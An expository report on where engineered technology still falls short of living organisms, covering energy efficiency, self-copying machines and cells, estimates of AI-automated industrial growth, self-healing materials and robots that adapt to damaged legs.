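# Capabilities where engineered technology still has not matched living organisms

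## What does it mean for a machine to match an organism?

Organisms and machines do many of the same jobs. Both move, pump fluids, capture sunlight, detect signals and build complicated structures, and engineering is far ahead at some of these jobs and far behind at others. An SR-71 Blackbird jet flies at nearly 2,000 miles per hour, about forty times the speed of a pigeon. Yet no machine can do what the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* does every 20 minutes at its fastest, which is to take in nutrients and turn them into a second working bacterium. Martin (2026), in *Demand-only energetics at 120 ATP per glucose*, points out that at this rate the descendants of one cell would outweigh the Earth in less than 48 hours, if the food never ran out. The closest artificial approach is SpudCell, a synthetic cell that a University of Minnesota group announced in July 2026. It grows and divides, but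 it needs a lot of outside help and breaks down after five generations, as Youmshajekian (2026) reports in *Did scientists just create synthetic life?*

### Energy and scale

Comparisons between organisms and machines cover such wide ranges that people usually state them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A machine three orders of magnitude worse than an organ needs a thousand times as much energy, mass or money to do the same work.

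The relevant energy here is free energy, the part of a system's energy that can do useful work at a given temperature. The molecules in a cup of lukewarm water have plenty of energy in their random motion, but in an equally warm room almost none of it can do work. The typical scale of this random energy is the thermal energy, kT, which is about 4 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. A protein-sized machine that uses much less than kT of free energy per step slips backward almost as often as it moves forward.

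Cells power most of their work with ATP, a small molecule that releases free energy when it breaks down. *Evolutionary bioenergetics of sporulation* puts the release at about 30 kilojoules per mole under standard conditions, which is 5 × 10^-20 joules per molecule, or roughly 12 times the thermal energy. Because nearly every process in every organism uses ATP, biologists can use it as a common unit to add up the energy used by very different activities, a practice that *Membranes, energetics, and evolution across the prokaryote-eukaryote divide* defends. Martin estimates that *E. coli* uses about 10 billion ATP per division. The biologist Michael Lynch's method gives about 40 billion, which Martin argues is more than the cell could extract from its sugar. Even at the higher figure, producing a new bacterium takes two billionths of a joule.

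### Four senses of matching

Peak performance is the best result a system can reach, regardless of the resources it uses. The Blackbird easily beats the pigeon on absolute speed, but the result depends on the units. The pigeon is faster relative to its length. ScienceBlog's *Birds, bats and insects hold secrets for aerospace engineers* puts the pigeon at 75 body lengths per second and the jet at 32.

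Running efficiency is the energy or mass that a system needs for a given output, and manufacturing requirements are the resources needed to build it. A machine may run efficiently for years and still have taken thousands of times more energy to build than the organ that does the same job.

The hardest thing to match is an organism's combination of functions. An animal's leg has to be strong, light, springy and well coordinated, and it also has to grow and heal. Outperforming an animal in one component can make little difference to overall performance. Legged robots' motors already exceed muscle in power density and peak torque, yet the robots still run much more slowly than animals, as *Breaking speed scaling in quadrupedal robots via Huygens' coupled-pendulum dynamics* (2026) reports. A fair comparison of running speed has to account for size, since larger mammals run faster up to a point.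 The scaling law used in the paper predicts a top speed of roughly 60 kilometres per hour for a 50-kilogram mammal.

How closely flying machines match flying animals in energy efficiency depends heavily on the measure used. In 2020 Ronny Fernandez compared two animals with nine machines in *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?*, written for AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. Measured by distance per unit of energy, the monarch butterfly was 3,000 to 20,000 times better than the best machine, a model aircraft that crossed the Atlantic on a gallon of fuel. A second measure also multiplied distance by the mass carried. On that measure the albatross came first, but it was only two to eight times better than a Boeing 747, which was about three times better than the butterfly.

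The butterfly's ranking changes when mass is counted because it weighs about half a gram and the airliner about 300 tonnes. A measure that ignores mass mostly favors small fliers. For anyone who wants to move cargo, distance times mass is the sensible measure, and by that measure engineers are within a factor of ten of the best animal in the sample. Wind may explain some of the remaining gap. Albatrosses and monarchs both draw energy from moving air, and *Flights of wonder*, an AI Impacts summary of the study, notes that the monarch's figure leaves that energy out.

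### Where the parts come from

Engineers can also match an organism's performance by using biology's own parts, so this report sorts systems into three groups by what they contain. A wholly synthetic system has no component taken or closely copied from an organism. A Boeing 747 is wholly synthetic, even if its designers learned from birds. A system redesigned from biology begins as a natural organism or molecule, which engineers then alter. JCVI-syn3A, for example, is a bacterium whose genome researchers cut down to fewer than 500 genes. A system assembled from borrowed biological parts combines proteins, DNA or cells from organisms, or close copies of them, in a new arrangement. If a system mixes materials, its group depends on the component that does the job in question. A replacement heart valve made of pig tissue on a metal frame is borrowed biology, because the tissue is the part that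 opens and closes.

SpudCell is a useful test of this rule. *This synthetic cell is a 'meaningful' step towards building life from scratch* (Henderson, 2026) reports that its makers assembled it from non-living chemicals, but such chemicals can still carry an evolved design. SpudCell stores its instructions in a genome and depends on ribosomes, the molecular machines that translate genes into proteins in every living cell, so it belongs with the borrowed parts.

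Redesigning an organism is still impressive, but evolution produced much of the resulting performance, whereas a wholly synthetic success shows that engineers found their own way to it. *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell* estimates that JCVI-syn3A uses about 47 millimoles of ATP per gram of growth, compared with 54 for *E. coli*. The engineers who made JCVI-syn3A removed many genes, but they did not have to invent its energy efficiency, which is close to that of an ordinary bacterium.

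### An informal survey of the gap

An informal, undated survey estimated the size of the gap across many technologies. Scott Alexander (2022), in *Biological anchors*, credits the survey to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* also credits him as the source of a chart of the results, which appeared in the biological anchors forecast, a 2020 estimate of the computing that powerful AI would need. Christiano concluded that human artifacts typically need two to three orders of magnitude more energy or mass than their biological counterparts for the same performance. Manufacturing costs differ by a further two to four orders of magnitude. Christiano had expected a larger gap, and found it surprisingly consistent across technologies.

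| Machine | Biological counterpart | Measure | Machine's standing, in powers of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialysis machine | Kidney | Energy cost | 3 worse |
| Artificial heart | Heart | Energy cost | 1–2 worse |
| Solar power | Photosynthesis | Efficiency | 1 better |
| Solar power | Photosynthesis | Payback period | 4 worse |
| Chemical energy storage | Liver | Payback period | 2 worse |
| V100 computer chip | Brain | Operations per watt | 1–2 worse |
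| V100 computer chip | Brain | Energy cost of manufacture | 4 worse |
| Photodetector | Eye | Overall performance for a given power | 3–4 worse |
| Locomotion | Animal movement | Energy cost | 2 worse |

Several rows depend on how much energy went into making a machine. Christiano estimated this from the machine's price, at $0.05 per kilowatt-hour, so a $1,000 machine counts as 20,000 kilowatt-hours. But a price also covers wages, rent and profit, while the biological side of the comparison counts only energy. Christiano accepted that the conversion might favor evolution by up to about a factor of ten.

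Solar panels allow a direct check of the price method, because researchers have measured the energy that goes into them. At $1 per watt of capacity and five hours of strong sun a day, the method implies that a solar installation needs about 4,000 days to generate as much energy as went into it. *Photovoltaics Report* (Philipps and Warmuth, 2026) puts the time at about one year, depending on location. An earlier edition gave a range from 0.44 years in India to 1.42 in Canada, according to *India offers fastest energy payback on silicon solar rooftop systems* (pv magazine India, 2021). So the price method overstates the energy by a factor of about eleven, which is about as large an error as Christiano warned of. With the one-year figure, the gap between solar panels and the survey's benchmark, water plants that double in half a day, falls from four orders of magnitude to just under three.

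I would still not read that as the panel doing nearly as well as it looks.

After a solar panel has generated as much energy as it took to make, a factory still has to use that electricity to build another panel, whereas a water plant that has doubled has already produced a second plant.

Some of the survey's arithmetic is also wrong. It lists the area of a panel of 60 cells, each 156 millimetres square, as about 10 square metres, but the cells cover only about 1.5. This error understates the leaf's weight advantage. With the right area, a rice leaf is some 250 to 600 times lighter than a panel of equal size, not the 50 times Christiano calculated. A separate calculation overstates the manufacturing gap between panels and leaves, putting it at six orders of magnitude. It uses 40 grams for 10 square metres of leaf, although the survey's own figure of 20 to 50 grams per square metre implies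 200 to 500 grams. It also applies the energy content of wet spinach to what is normally a dry weight. Dry leaf holds about 4 kilocalories per gram, so the leaves embody one or two kilowatt-hours, while panels of the same area, with a one-year energy payback, embody about 3,700. The gap is therefore a factor of a few thousand, or between three and four orders of magnitude.

Artificial organs compare better with natural ones than the table suggests. *Learning from the kidney* gives 440 kilocalories per kilogram per day for both kidney and heart, so a pair of 150-gram kidneys uses about 6 watts. Christiano guessed about half a watt, in proportion to their mass, but kidneys use unusually large amounts of energy for their mass. A dialysis machine averages about 170 watts over the week, which is nearly 30 times as much power as the kidneys use, not a thousand times. For hearts, the gap in power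 nearly disappears. The HeartMate 3, an implanted pump that assists the left side of the heart, draws 3 to 7 watts, according to *Impact of an Accessory for Left Ventricular Assist Devices*, while a 300-gram heart uses about 6 watts.

Neither the dialysis machine nor the heart pump replaces the organ it supports. Dialysis cleans the blood for a few hours at a time and makes none of the kidney's hormones. The heart pump assists a heart that is still in place, and its batteries last 10 to 17 hours. These machines come close to the organs in running efficiency but fall far short of matching their combined capabilities.

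Other rows have less support. The survey contains no worked calculation for locomotion, and the flight study found a much smaller gap when it included mass. For the eye, Christiano multiplied together a 2003 camera sensor's shortfalls in power, speed and precision, and called the method dubious. The entry for chemical storage is two orders of magnitude, but the calculation behind it gives about three.

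The general claim that machines tend to require more energy than organisms, especially to make, holds up reasonably well, but the gap is not consistent. Even in the original table, machines range from ten times better than organisms to ten thousand times worse, and the corrections change individual rows by different amounts. Nine hand-picked rows on six different measures are also too few to establish a typical value.

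AI Impacts planned a project to collect better data. *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* (2019) lists 32 candidate problems, including swimming, pumping blood, producing light and sticking to surfaces. AI Impacts wanted to track engineers' performance over time and find out how long they took to match evolution's best design, how efficient the first matching machines were, and how closely those machines resembled the organism. The flight study followed in 2020, but the project page still lists no overall results.

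The list of 32 problems omits self-copying, healing and the growth of a body from a single cell. Most of the problems on it have an obvious machine to compare with the organism and a quantity to measure, which makes comparison possible but leaves out tasks with no competing machine. Christiano's survey has a similar bias. Christiano observed that for many organs, a device a hundred times less efficient than the original would be useless as a replacement, so few people invest in building one and there is no device to list in the table.

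## Can any machine build a complete copy of itself?

No engineered machine can yet take in raw materials and turn them into a working copy of itself. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how such a machine could be organized in the late 1940s, several years before anyone knew the structure of DNA. Engineers have not yet built a machine that can make all of its own parts. Their self-copying systems so far rely on people to supply the parts that are hardest to make.

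### Von Neumann's scheme

There is a plausible argument that machines can only build things simpler than themselves. A machine that builds another needs both a complete description of the other machine and the equipment to build it, so it ought to be more complicated than what it builds. Self-copying looks even harder, because the description is part of the machine and would have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another, without end.

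Von Neumann (1951), in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, avoided the regress by using one set of stored instructions in two ways. The machine sits in a reservoir of loose components. Its constructor builds whatever the instructions describe, its copier duplicates any set of instructions without interpreting it, and its controller switches the other two on in the right order.

The instructions describe the constructor, copier and controller, but not themselves. Reproduction then takes three steps:

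1. The constructor follows the instructions and builds a new constructor, copier and controller.
2. The copier duplicates the instructions.
3. The controller inserts the duplicate into the new machine and releases it.

To copy itself completely, the machine must both follow its instructions to build the offspring and copy them into it. Without that copy, the offspring could build nothing, and copying alone would produce only instructions. The instructions don't have to describe themselves, because the copier treats them like any other object.

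This arrangement also lets a line of machines evolve. A change in the instructions alters the offspring, and the copier passes the change on to later generations. Von Neumann expected most random changes to be fatal. But the instructions can describe an extra product that plays no part in copying, and a change to that description leaves the machine able to reproduce. Von Neumann was looking for the requirements for evolution; simpler schemes would have been enough for replication alone, as *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* points out.

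In a cell, the instructions are the DNA. The constructor is the ribosomes, together with the enzymes that transcribe DNA into the RNA that ribosomes read. DNA polymerase and its helper proteins do the copying, and the proteins that time DNA replication and cell division act as the controller. Von Neumann compared the instructions to genes, but suspected that real genes hold general cues rather than a complete description. That view is closer to how an embryo develops.

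A bacterium can double only as fast as its ribosomes can make the protein for new ribosomes. Each ribosome contains about 7,500 amino acids of protein and can join about 20 amino acids per second, so it needs 375 seconds, just over six minutes, to make the protein for another. New ribosomes can start work before the whole set has doubled, which lowers the theoretical minimum doubling time to a little over four minutes (375 seconds times the natural logarithm of 2). But a cell that made only ribosomes could not feed itself or copy its DNA. When *E. coli* doubles in 20 minutes, its ribosomes must use about 22% of their capacity to make ribosomal protein. The four-minute minimum comes from the ribosome's speed and is separate from the physicist Jeremy England's lower bound on the heat that copying must release.

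### Closure and the last few percent

Von Neumann thought that a self-copying machine could be built from about a dozen kinds of elementary part, but he did not require the machine to make those parts. This matters because complicated parts can make self-copying trivial. Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, give the example of a robot that "reproduces" by inserting a fuse into another robot that is otherwise complete.

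Engineers ask about closure, the share of parts, materials and instructions that a self-copying system can supply for itself. Freitas and Gilbreath edited the report of a 1980 NASA summer study that applied the idea to a design for a 100-ton factory on the Moon, which would mine lunar soil and make 100 tons of its own components each year. The design was only a rough proof of principle, but the team's analysis of closure is still useful.

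It is hard for a factory to make all its own parts because each machine added to make a missing part has parts of its own. Suppose a factory starts with n kinds of part, and making each kind requires, on average, r new kinds. The full list is n(1 + r + r² + …), which equals n/(1 − r) if r is below 1 and grows without limit otherwise. A factory that starts with 100 kinds of part needs 200 in all if r is 0.5, and 10,000 if r is 0.99.

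Materials also get harder to supply as a factory approaches full self-sufficiency. The NASA team calculated that a factory could get more than 90% of its materials by processing 2 to 14 kilograms of lunar soil per kilogram of finished product, depending on the design. To get all of them, a factory built from 18 chemical elements would need 45 kilograms of soil, and one that used the 84 elements in the American industrial mix would need nearly 3,000. The team suggested that it might be cheaper to get only 90–95% of the materials from lunar soil and import the rest from Earth.

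Engineers call such imports vitamin parts. Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had estimated that 90–96% closure was achievable, with microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments among the likely imports. These parts weigh little but take special equipment to make. A bearing needs hard, almost perfectly round balls, and an electric motor needs magnets and tightly wound insulated wire, so making either one requires materials and processes that a simple metal workshop would not otherwise need.

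Chips are the worst case for a machine that has to copy itself. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, estimate that a chip-making machine may weigh about 35,000 times as much as its product. At one chip a minute, it would take 24 days to make its own weight in chips, and these would not add up to a second machine, because chips make up very little of the machine. A ribosome, which consists of protein and RNA, can make its own weight in protein in about 20 minutes.

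Organisms need vitamins too. Freitas and Merkle note that humans, unlike most other vertebrates, cannot make vitamin C. But *E. coli* can live on sugar and a few mineral salts, and it makes every complicated part itself. Machines tend to make the heavy, simple parts and import the complicated ones, so a closure figure based on mass makes them look much closer to self-sufficient than they are.

### Printers and robots that assemble robots

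*RepRap* (Jones, Haufe and colleagues, 2011) describes an open-source 3D printer intended to make parts for more printers. In 2008 the first version printed all of its own printable parts, which made up 48% of its parts, excluding fasteners, according to *RepRap Project*. A later design, Snappy, prints 86 of its 110 pieces, or 78%, and Guinness World Records' *Most 3D-printed 3D printer* lists it as the record holder.

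Snappy's designer replaced some belts and bearings with printed gears that run along toothed bars. Hackaday's *The Most Self-Replicating RepRap Yet* explains that the motors, screws and electronics still come from factories. The plastic filament does too, and a person has to assemble the printer. The 78% figure also counts a plastic clip and a motor as one piece each, though the motor is far harder to make.

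Other robots can assemble themselves from parts but cannot make the parts. *Robot Metabolism* (Wyder et al., 2025) describes Truss Links, built at Columbia University, which are motorized bars that lengthen, shorten and join through magnets at their ends. Loose links combined into flat shapes and then into a tetrahedron, which moved downhill about two-thirds faster when it added another link as a walking stick. The paper calls this a kind of metabolism, but the robot consumes only other finished robots, since every link already has its own motors, battery and electronics.

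Abdel-Rahman and colleagues at MIT designed small robots that build structures out of lattice blocks (*Self-replicating hierarchical modular robotic swarms*, 2022). The robots are made of similar modules, so they can also assemble more robots, or larger ones, when that would speed up the job. However, people must supply the blocks and the motorized joints.

Xenobots, which are small swimming clumps of frog cells, are a biological version of the same arrangement. *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms* (Kriegman et al., 2021) reports that xenobots moving around a dish of loose frog cells pushed the cells into piles, and that large enough piles grew into new swimming clumps. A C-shaped design found by a computer search replicated this way for up to four generations. The parents only push the cells together. Each loose cell already contains a complete frog genome and its own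 ribosomes, so xenobots are a long way from building themselves out of simple materials.

### Cells built from parts

The synthetic cell SpudCell comes closer to building a complete copy of itself than any of these robots, because it copies its DNA as well as growing and dividing. Its genome has 90,000 base pairs, split across seven pieces, according to the University of Minnesota's *World's first synthetic cell with a complete life cycle* (2026).

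SpudCell is a bubble of fatty molecules that feeds by merging with smaller bubbles. A protein in its membrane attracts them, the membranes fuse, and the contents spill inside. These contents include sugar, lipids, enzymes and ribosomes, according to Quanta Magazine's *For the First Time, a Cell Built From Scratch Grows and Divides*. SpudCell lacks the internal scaffold of protein fibers that helps natural cells divide. Instead, it attracts proteins to its surface until the crowding bends the membrane and splits the cell in two.

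In von Neumann's terms, SpudCell has a copier but cannot build its constructor. Its ribosomes come from *E. coli*, and its genome has no genes for making new ones, or for the metabolism that would turn food into most of its other components. Biologists had speculated that a living cell might manage with as few as 113,000 base pairs. SpudCell's genome is smaller, but that doesn't show the estimate was too high, because it lacks genes for work that a living cell has to do.

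The borrowed ribosomes may also help explain why the cells falter after five generations. Youmshajekian reports one suggestion that the ribosomes become too thinly spread as the cells divide. Faulty inheritance is another possibility, because only about 30% of the cells still have a full genome after five rounds of division. If the rate of loss is steady, that share falls by about a fifth with each division.

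SpudCell can undergo selection, but it does not generate useful variation on its own because the enzyme that copies its DNA makes too few mistakes. When the Minnesota researchers made a variant that produced more of the fusion protein, it outcompeted the original within five generations.

Other groups are working on the missing pieces. In *PURE makes PURE*, Mottaghi and Maerkl (2025) used PURE, a mixture of purified molecules that makes proteins from DNA outside a cell. They got it to make all 36 of its non-ribosomal proteins in a single reaction, and after purification those proteins formed a working PURE system. This fills a large gap, but the ribosomes still came from outside and the researchers did the purifying. Ribosomes are harder to make because each contains dozens of proteins and several strands of RNA that have to come together in the right order. *A synthetic cell with integrated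 DNA self-replication and lipid biosynthesis* combines DNA copying with production of membrane material to address another of SpudCell's imports.

Stripped-down bacteria already do all of this. JCVI-syn3.0 has a genome of about 530,000 base pairs, roughly half the size of its natural ancestor's and six times the size of SpudCell's. It makes its own ribosomes and keeps dividing as long as a rich broth supplies many of its molecular building blocks. It copies itself completely, but it is a redesigned organism rather than an engineered machine. Researchers later put a few genes back to make its division more regular, which led to JCVI-syn3A.

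### The economy as a self-copying machine

In *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, Carl Feynman (2024) proposes a much more self-sufficient machine called the Autofac. It would be a metal shed about a metre across, weighing 50 kilograms and containing robot arms and miniature machine tools. An AI system in a distant data center would run it. Given a 60-kilogram package of steel castings, electronics and other parts, the Autofac would build a second Autofac.

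Feynman estimates that a human machinist would need about a year to make a full set of machine tools. Tools at one-fifth scale work five times as fast, and a machine that runs without breaks gains another factor of four. Feynman then doubles the time to allow for clumsiness, which gives a tenth of a year, or about five weeks.

Steel would make up 92% of the Autofac's inputs by weight, and lubricant and cutting fluid another 6%. The remaining 2%, about a kilogram, would include the electronics, copper wire and grinding wheels. The shed would draw 3 kilowatts of electricity, which over five weeks comes to about 180 megajoules per kilogram of Autofac, not counting the energy used to make the steel. *E. coli* uses about 7 megajoules of ATP energy per kilogram of dry mass, so the Autofac would use more than 20 times as much energy per kilogram.

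Nobody has built an Autofac. One commenter on the proposal objected that its kilogram of imports accounts for far more of the effort than its weight suggests, and I think that's right. The plan eventually calls for a billion of these packages, each with electronics that only an advanced industrial economy can make.

Feynman says that the smallest technological system able to reproduce itself physically is the entire economy. This is probably too strong because, as another commenter pointed out, an economy could presumably reproduce itself without making pianos. Freitas and Gilbreath said that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy was unknown. But no technological system smaller than the entire economy has yet reproduced itself, and the economy still needs people to do much of the work.

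Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, has estimated how fast industry could copy itself if machines did that work instead. Its paper *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) puts the initial doubling time at about a year, based on two calculations. One starts from American manufacturing, which produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital (the paper misprints both figures as billions). At that rate, manufacturing would take about two years to produce as much value as its capital is worth. Better management by AI might then make this two to four times faster.

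The other method starts with a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 of work a year, so it would pay for itself in five months. The cost of building new factories, and of building them quickly, raises the estimate to one to two years. Cheap AI labor lowers it to about one year. Forethought is not very confident in this estimate, and at one point gives "a few years" instead.

A weakness of the manufacturing calculation is that factories also make food, paper and medicine, which cannot serve as factory equipment. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, addresses this by using government tables of what 402 American industries buy from one another. The method, which also comes from von Neumann, requires each industry's output to cover the goods that other industries use up, the replacement of worn-out equipment, and new equipment in proportion to the growth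 rate. The fastest possible growth rate is the highest at which every industry can meet these demands.

Binder finds that a fully automated economy could double roughly every year, or every 20 months if it reinvested only half its output. A longer version of the calculation, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, allows for robots, computing, costlier mining and construction delays, and gives a range of nine months to 1.2 years. Machinery would take up 16 times its present share of output in such an economy, which would take several years to reach.

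The agreement between Forethought and Binder is weaker evidence than it looks, because Forethought credits Binder with helping to suggest its first method. Both also assume that AI and robots can do every necessary job. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* suspected that advanced chip production would be hard to double every year, which would make chips an obstacle to self-copying for a whole economy as well as for a small machine. In Binder's model, the doubling time at current factory hours rises from 1.2 to 2.1 years if robots and computing cost ten times as much. But higher costs are not quite the same problem as a chip industry that cannot expand fast enough.

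| Self-copying system | Doubling time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* | 20 minutes | Observed at its fastest |
| Fruit flies | Days | Observed in optimal conditions |
| Rats | About 6 weeks | Observed in good conditions |
| Autofac | 5 weeks | Proposed machine |
| NASA lunar factory | 1 year | Proposed machine |
| Fully automated industry | About 1 year | Economic estimate |

A bacterium doubles about 26,000 times as fast as automated industry is estimated to. Size explains much of the difference, because small objects have more surface for their mass and can take in material faster. Human populations have rarely doubled in less than 20 years, and on these estimates automated industry would double much faster than that. Forethought uses flies and rats to argue that machines might eventually double in days or weeks, and these animals do show that something with a brain can copy itself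 that quickly. But a fruit fly makes its muscles, eyes and brain out of rotting fruit and the yeast that grows on it, and no engineered machine of any size can make its own motors, sensors and chips from anything so simple.

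## Can machines and materials repair themselves as living tissue does?

An organism that can make all its own parts can also replace the ones that break or wear out. Engineers have made plastics that close their own cracks and robots that learn to walk with a missing leg. But the plastics depend on factory-made ingredients, and the robots do not replace the leg.

### How living tissue heals

A cut in human skin heals in four overlapping stages, described in *Establishment and translational evaluation of animal models for skin wound healing* (Zhang, Leng and colleagues, 2026). First, blood vessels at the wound narrow, and a mesh of the protein fibrin forms a clot. The clot stops the bleeding and acts as a scaffold for the cells that will rebuild the skin. It also releases chemicals that attract white blood cells, which begins the second stage, inflammation. White blood cells called neutrophils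 kill bacteria and break down dead tissue. Others, called macrophages, then eat the dying neutrophils, which switches the macrophages from promoting inflammation to promoting repair.

New tissue forms in the third stage. Skin cells crawl in from the edges of the wound, and cells called fibroblasts fill the gap with connective tissue. The growing tissue runs short of oxygen, so it releases signals that draw in new blood vessels. In the last stage, remodeling, fibroblasts replace the temporary material with stronger collagen. The injury starts the sequence, and each stage produces signals that start the next.

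A clean cut in skin closes in two or three weeks, but remodeling can continue for one or two years, according to *Skin and Wound Healing*. Even after remodeling, the scar has about 80% of the strength of uninjured skin and few hair follicles or glands. Human fetal skin, by contrast, heals without scarring until about 24 weeks of gestation, *Fibroblast Lineage Switching as the Developmental Origin of Scarring* reports. Diabetes can prevent normal repair by damaging small blood vessels and prolonging inflammation, and some diabetic wounds stay open for more than 12 weeks.

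Salamanders can regrow an entire leg. After an amputation, mature cells in the stump return to a less specialized state and multiply, forming a mass called a blastema. The blastema replaces only the lost tissue, as *Modeling proximalisation in axolotl limb regeneration* notes, so a salamander that loses a foot regrows only the foot. *Dorsoventral-mediated Shh induction is required for axolotl limb regeneration* reports that a limb without nerves forms no blastema. Salamander cells also retain information about their original position in the limb. According to Cherubino and McCusker (2026), in *The cellular logic of limb regeneration*, human limb cells retain similar information, but nobody knows why they cannot use it to rebuild a limb.

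Planarians, a group of small flatworms, can rebuild their whole body from a fragment of about 10,000 cells, according to *The “Stars and Stripes” Metaphor for Animal Regeneration*. Stem cells called neoblasts make up 25–30% of their cells. Rink (2012), in *Stem cell systems and regeneration in planaria*, describes an experiment in which researchers gave a worm enough radiation to destroy its stem cells, which is normally fatal, and then transplanted one neoblast from another worm. The host survived and became a healthy animal with the donor's genes. Only the tip of the head and the feeding tube lack neoblasts, and a piece cut from either cannot regrow.

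Much of the body's repair happens without any injury. A person replaces about 330 billion cells a day, according to the Weizmann Institute's *Cell Replacement by the Numbers*. About 90% of these are blood cells, and the day's total weighs a little under 100 grams. Heart muscle cells last far longer, but the proteins inside them are replaced often. *Turnover and replication analysis by isotope labeling (TRAIL)* gives a median half-life of 5.7 days for proteins in the mouse heart. At that rate, about 97% of a typical protein's molecules are new after a month.

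Bone combines routine replacement with targeted repair. Everyday loads produce tiny cracks that could eventually break the bone if they built up. A crack kills some of the cells embedded in the bone, and the dying cells trigger repair, as Waldorff, Christenson and colleagues (2009) explain in *Microdamage Repair and Remodeling Requires Mechanical Loading*. Other cells then dissolve the damaged bone and replace it with new bone. *A mathematical model of metacarpal subchondral bone adaptation, microdamage and repair* estimates that this removal is four to six times as likely at a crack as it would be by chance. However, dying cells send signals only briefly, and cracks far from a bone surface can remain for a long time, according to *Repair of Microdamage in Osteonal Cortical Bone Adjacent to Bone Screw*.

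### Materials that close their own cracks

In 2001 Scott White's group at the University of Illinois mixed microscopic capsules of a liquid healing agent into epoxy, a hard plastic, along with particles of a catalyst. A growing crack tears the capsules open. The liquid flows into the crack, meets the catalyst and hardens, which glues the two faces together without heat, pressure or human help. The epoxy recovered as much as 75% of its fracture toughness, or resistance to crack growth. After adjustments to the capsules and catalyst, 90% recovery soon became common (Materials Today, 2003).

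White saw little need to push recovery to 100%, because the next crack would probably open at some other defect. For the same reason, it is less of a drawback that each capsule works only once. This argument is weaker near a joint or a bolt hole, where stress concentrates and cracks are likely to return to the same place. Capsules also hold too little liquid to fill a wide crack, and most research on self-healing plastics has dealt with cracks less than a tenth of a millimetre across.

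Some self-healing concretes contain dormant bacteria instead of a synthetic glue. The bacteria become active when water seeps into a crack, which they then fill with limestone. Because living cells do the repair, these concretes don't show that technology can match living tissue without using organisms.

A network of channels can deliver much more liquid than capsules can, because an outside reservoir keeps it supplied. The University of Illinois' *Regenerating plastic grows back after damage* describes how White's group used channels to fill holes in plastic sheets. Two liquids run through neighboring channels. When damage breaks the channels, the liquids mix and set into a gel within about 30 seconds, much as blood clots. The gel clings to the edges of the hole and supports the liquid that follows, then takes more than an hour to harden into solid plastic. In a test on a hole 7 millimeters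 wide, a liquid that did not gel covered about 59% of the gap before gravity pulled much of it out.

PBS's *self healing plastic imitates human veins* reports that the group filled damaged regions more than 35 millimetres across. Clean round holes were harder to fill, probably because an impact leaves many cracks around a smaller hole. The original system completely filled round holes up to 9 millimetres wide, and two years later the group reached 11.2 millimetres under the best conditions. The method worked far better when the sheet lay flat. In an upright sheet, the liquids pooled at the bottom of the hole and the gel blocked some of the channels.

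Channels in self-healing materials allow repeated repairs, but hardened plastic builds up in them like scar tissue and eventually blocks them. Turicek, Phillips and colleagues point out in *Self-healing for the long haul* (2026) that these materials, unlike animals and plants, cannot grow new channels.

Other materials heal because their chemical bonds can re-form after breaking. Soft gels can often heal as soon as the broken faces touch, but hard structural plastics usually need heat or light as well. The bonds cannot re-form across an open gap.

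Turicek and colleagues at North Carolina State University used re-forming bonds to repair a glass-fiber composite. Aircraft and wind turbines use similar materials, made of layers of fiber held together by plastic. The layers can peel apart, which is called delamination. To repair it, the group printed strips of a softer plastic between the layers and embedded thin electric heaters. Fifteen minutes of heating to 130°C melts the strips, and the molten plastic spreads through the crack. As the plastic cools, its molecules tangle and bond again. The epoxy around the strips stays solid because it softens only at about 140°C.

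A machine split a small glass-fiber composite beam along 50 millimeters of its length, then closed the crack and healed it. It repeated this cycle 1,000 times in about 40 days, compared with the previous record of 100 cycles. After the first repair, separating the layers took about 175% as much energy as it does in a plain composite. This figure peaked at about 230% early in the test, fell below 100% after about 500 cycles and ended at 60%. Broken glass fibers had collected in the crack and obstructed the bonding, and the chemical reactions that helped the two plastics stick together had declined.

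The new material is about three times as hard to split as a plain composite even before it is damaged, so using the plain composite as the baseline overstates how well the repairs work. Compared with its own undamaged state, the new material recovered about 57% of its resistance to splitting after the first repair and 19% after the last. The capsule results must be converted before they can be compared with these, because they measure the load at which a crack grows, and the energy required rises with the square of that load. In terms of energy, White's 75% becomes about 56%, almost the same as the new material's first repair.

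NC State says the technique could extend the lifetime of composites by centuries. At one repair every three months, the first 500 cycles would last about 125 years. But the test covered only one type of damage and ran 1,000 repairs in 40 days, whereas a wing can also suffer broken fibers and has to survive decades of weather. Power is another obstacle, because the heaters drew about 12 watts for a beam of 25 by 140 millimetres, or more than 3 kilowatts per square metre.

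### Robots that work around damage

An injured dog can move about by limping long before its leg heals. Robots can now also learn to limp on a damaged leg, but the leg does not heal.

*Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) describes a six-legged robot that compensated for damage by finding a new way to walk. Before the damage, a computer simulated millions of gaits and stored about 13,000 good ones, which differed in how much they used each leg. When damage slowed the robot down, it tried a promising gait from this set, measured the resulting speed and revised its predictions for similar gaits. For example, if a gait that relied heavily on one leg failed, the robot lowered its predicted speeds for others that relied on that leg. It stopped searching when a gait reached at least 90% of the best speed it predicted for any stored gait. This typically took eight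 attempts and about a minute.

The undamaged robot walked at 0.32 metres per second. With one leg missing, it reached only 0.04 using a standard gait, but it found another gait that reached 0.21. With two legs missing, it reached 0.17. It adapted without identifying which legs were damaged. Replacing lost material also helped. After a makeshift repair to the tip of one leg, the robot reached 0.30 metres per second, faster than with any of the unrepaired injuries.

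More recent robots can adapt in seconds. *LocoFormer* (2025) describes a single control system trained on a wide variety of robot bodies. When researchers locked one knee of a four-legged robot, it tipped forward, but within two or three seconds it had shifted its weight back and begun to walk on the other three legs. When they cut off its lower legs, it took seven or eight seconds to start moving by swinging its thighs widely. Its training had included neither kind of damage. In *Evolutionary Gait Reconfiguration in Damaged Legged Robots* (2025), a six-legged robot first finds a way to stay stable and then searches for a good gait. It can recover from the loss of one or two legs, but the method does not yet cover partial damage to a leg.

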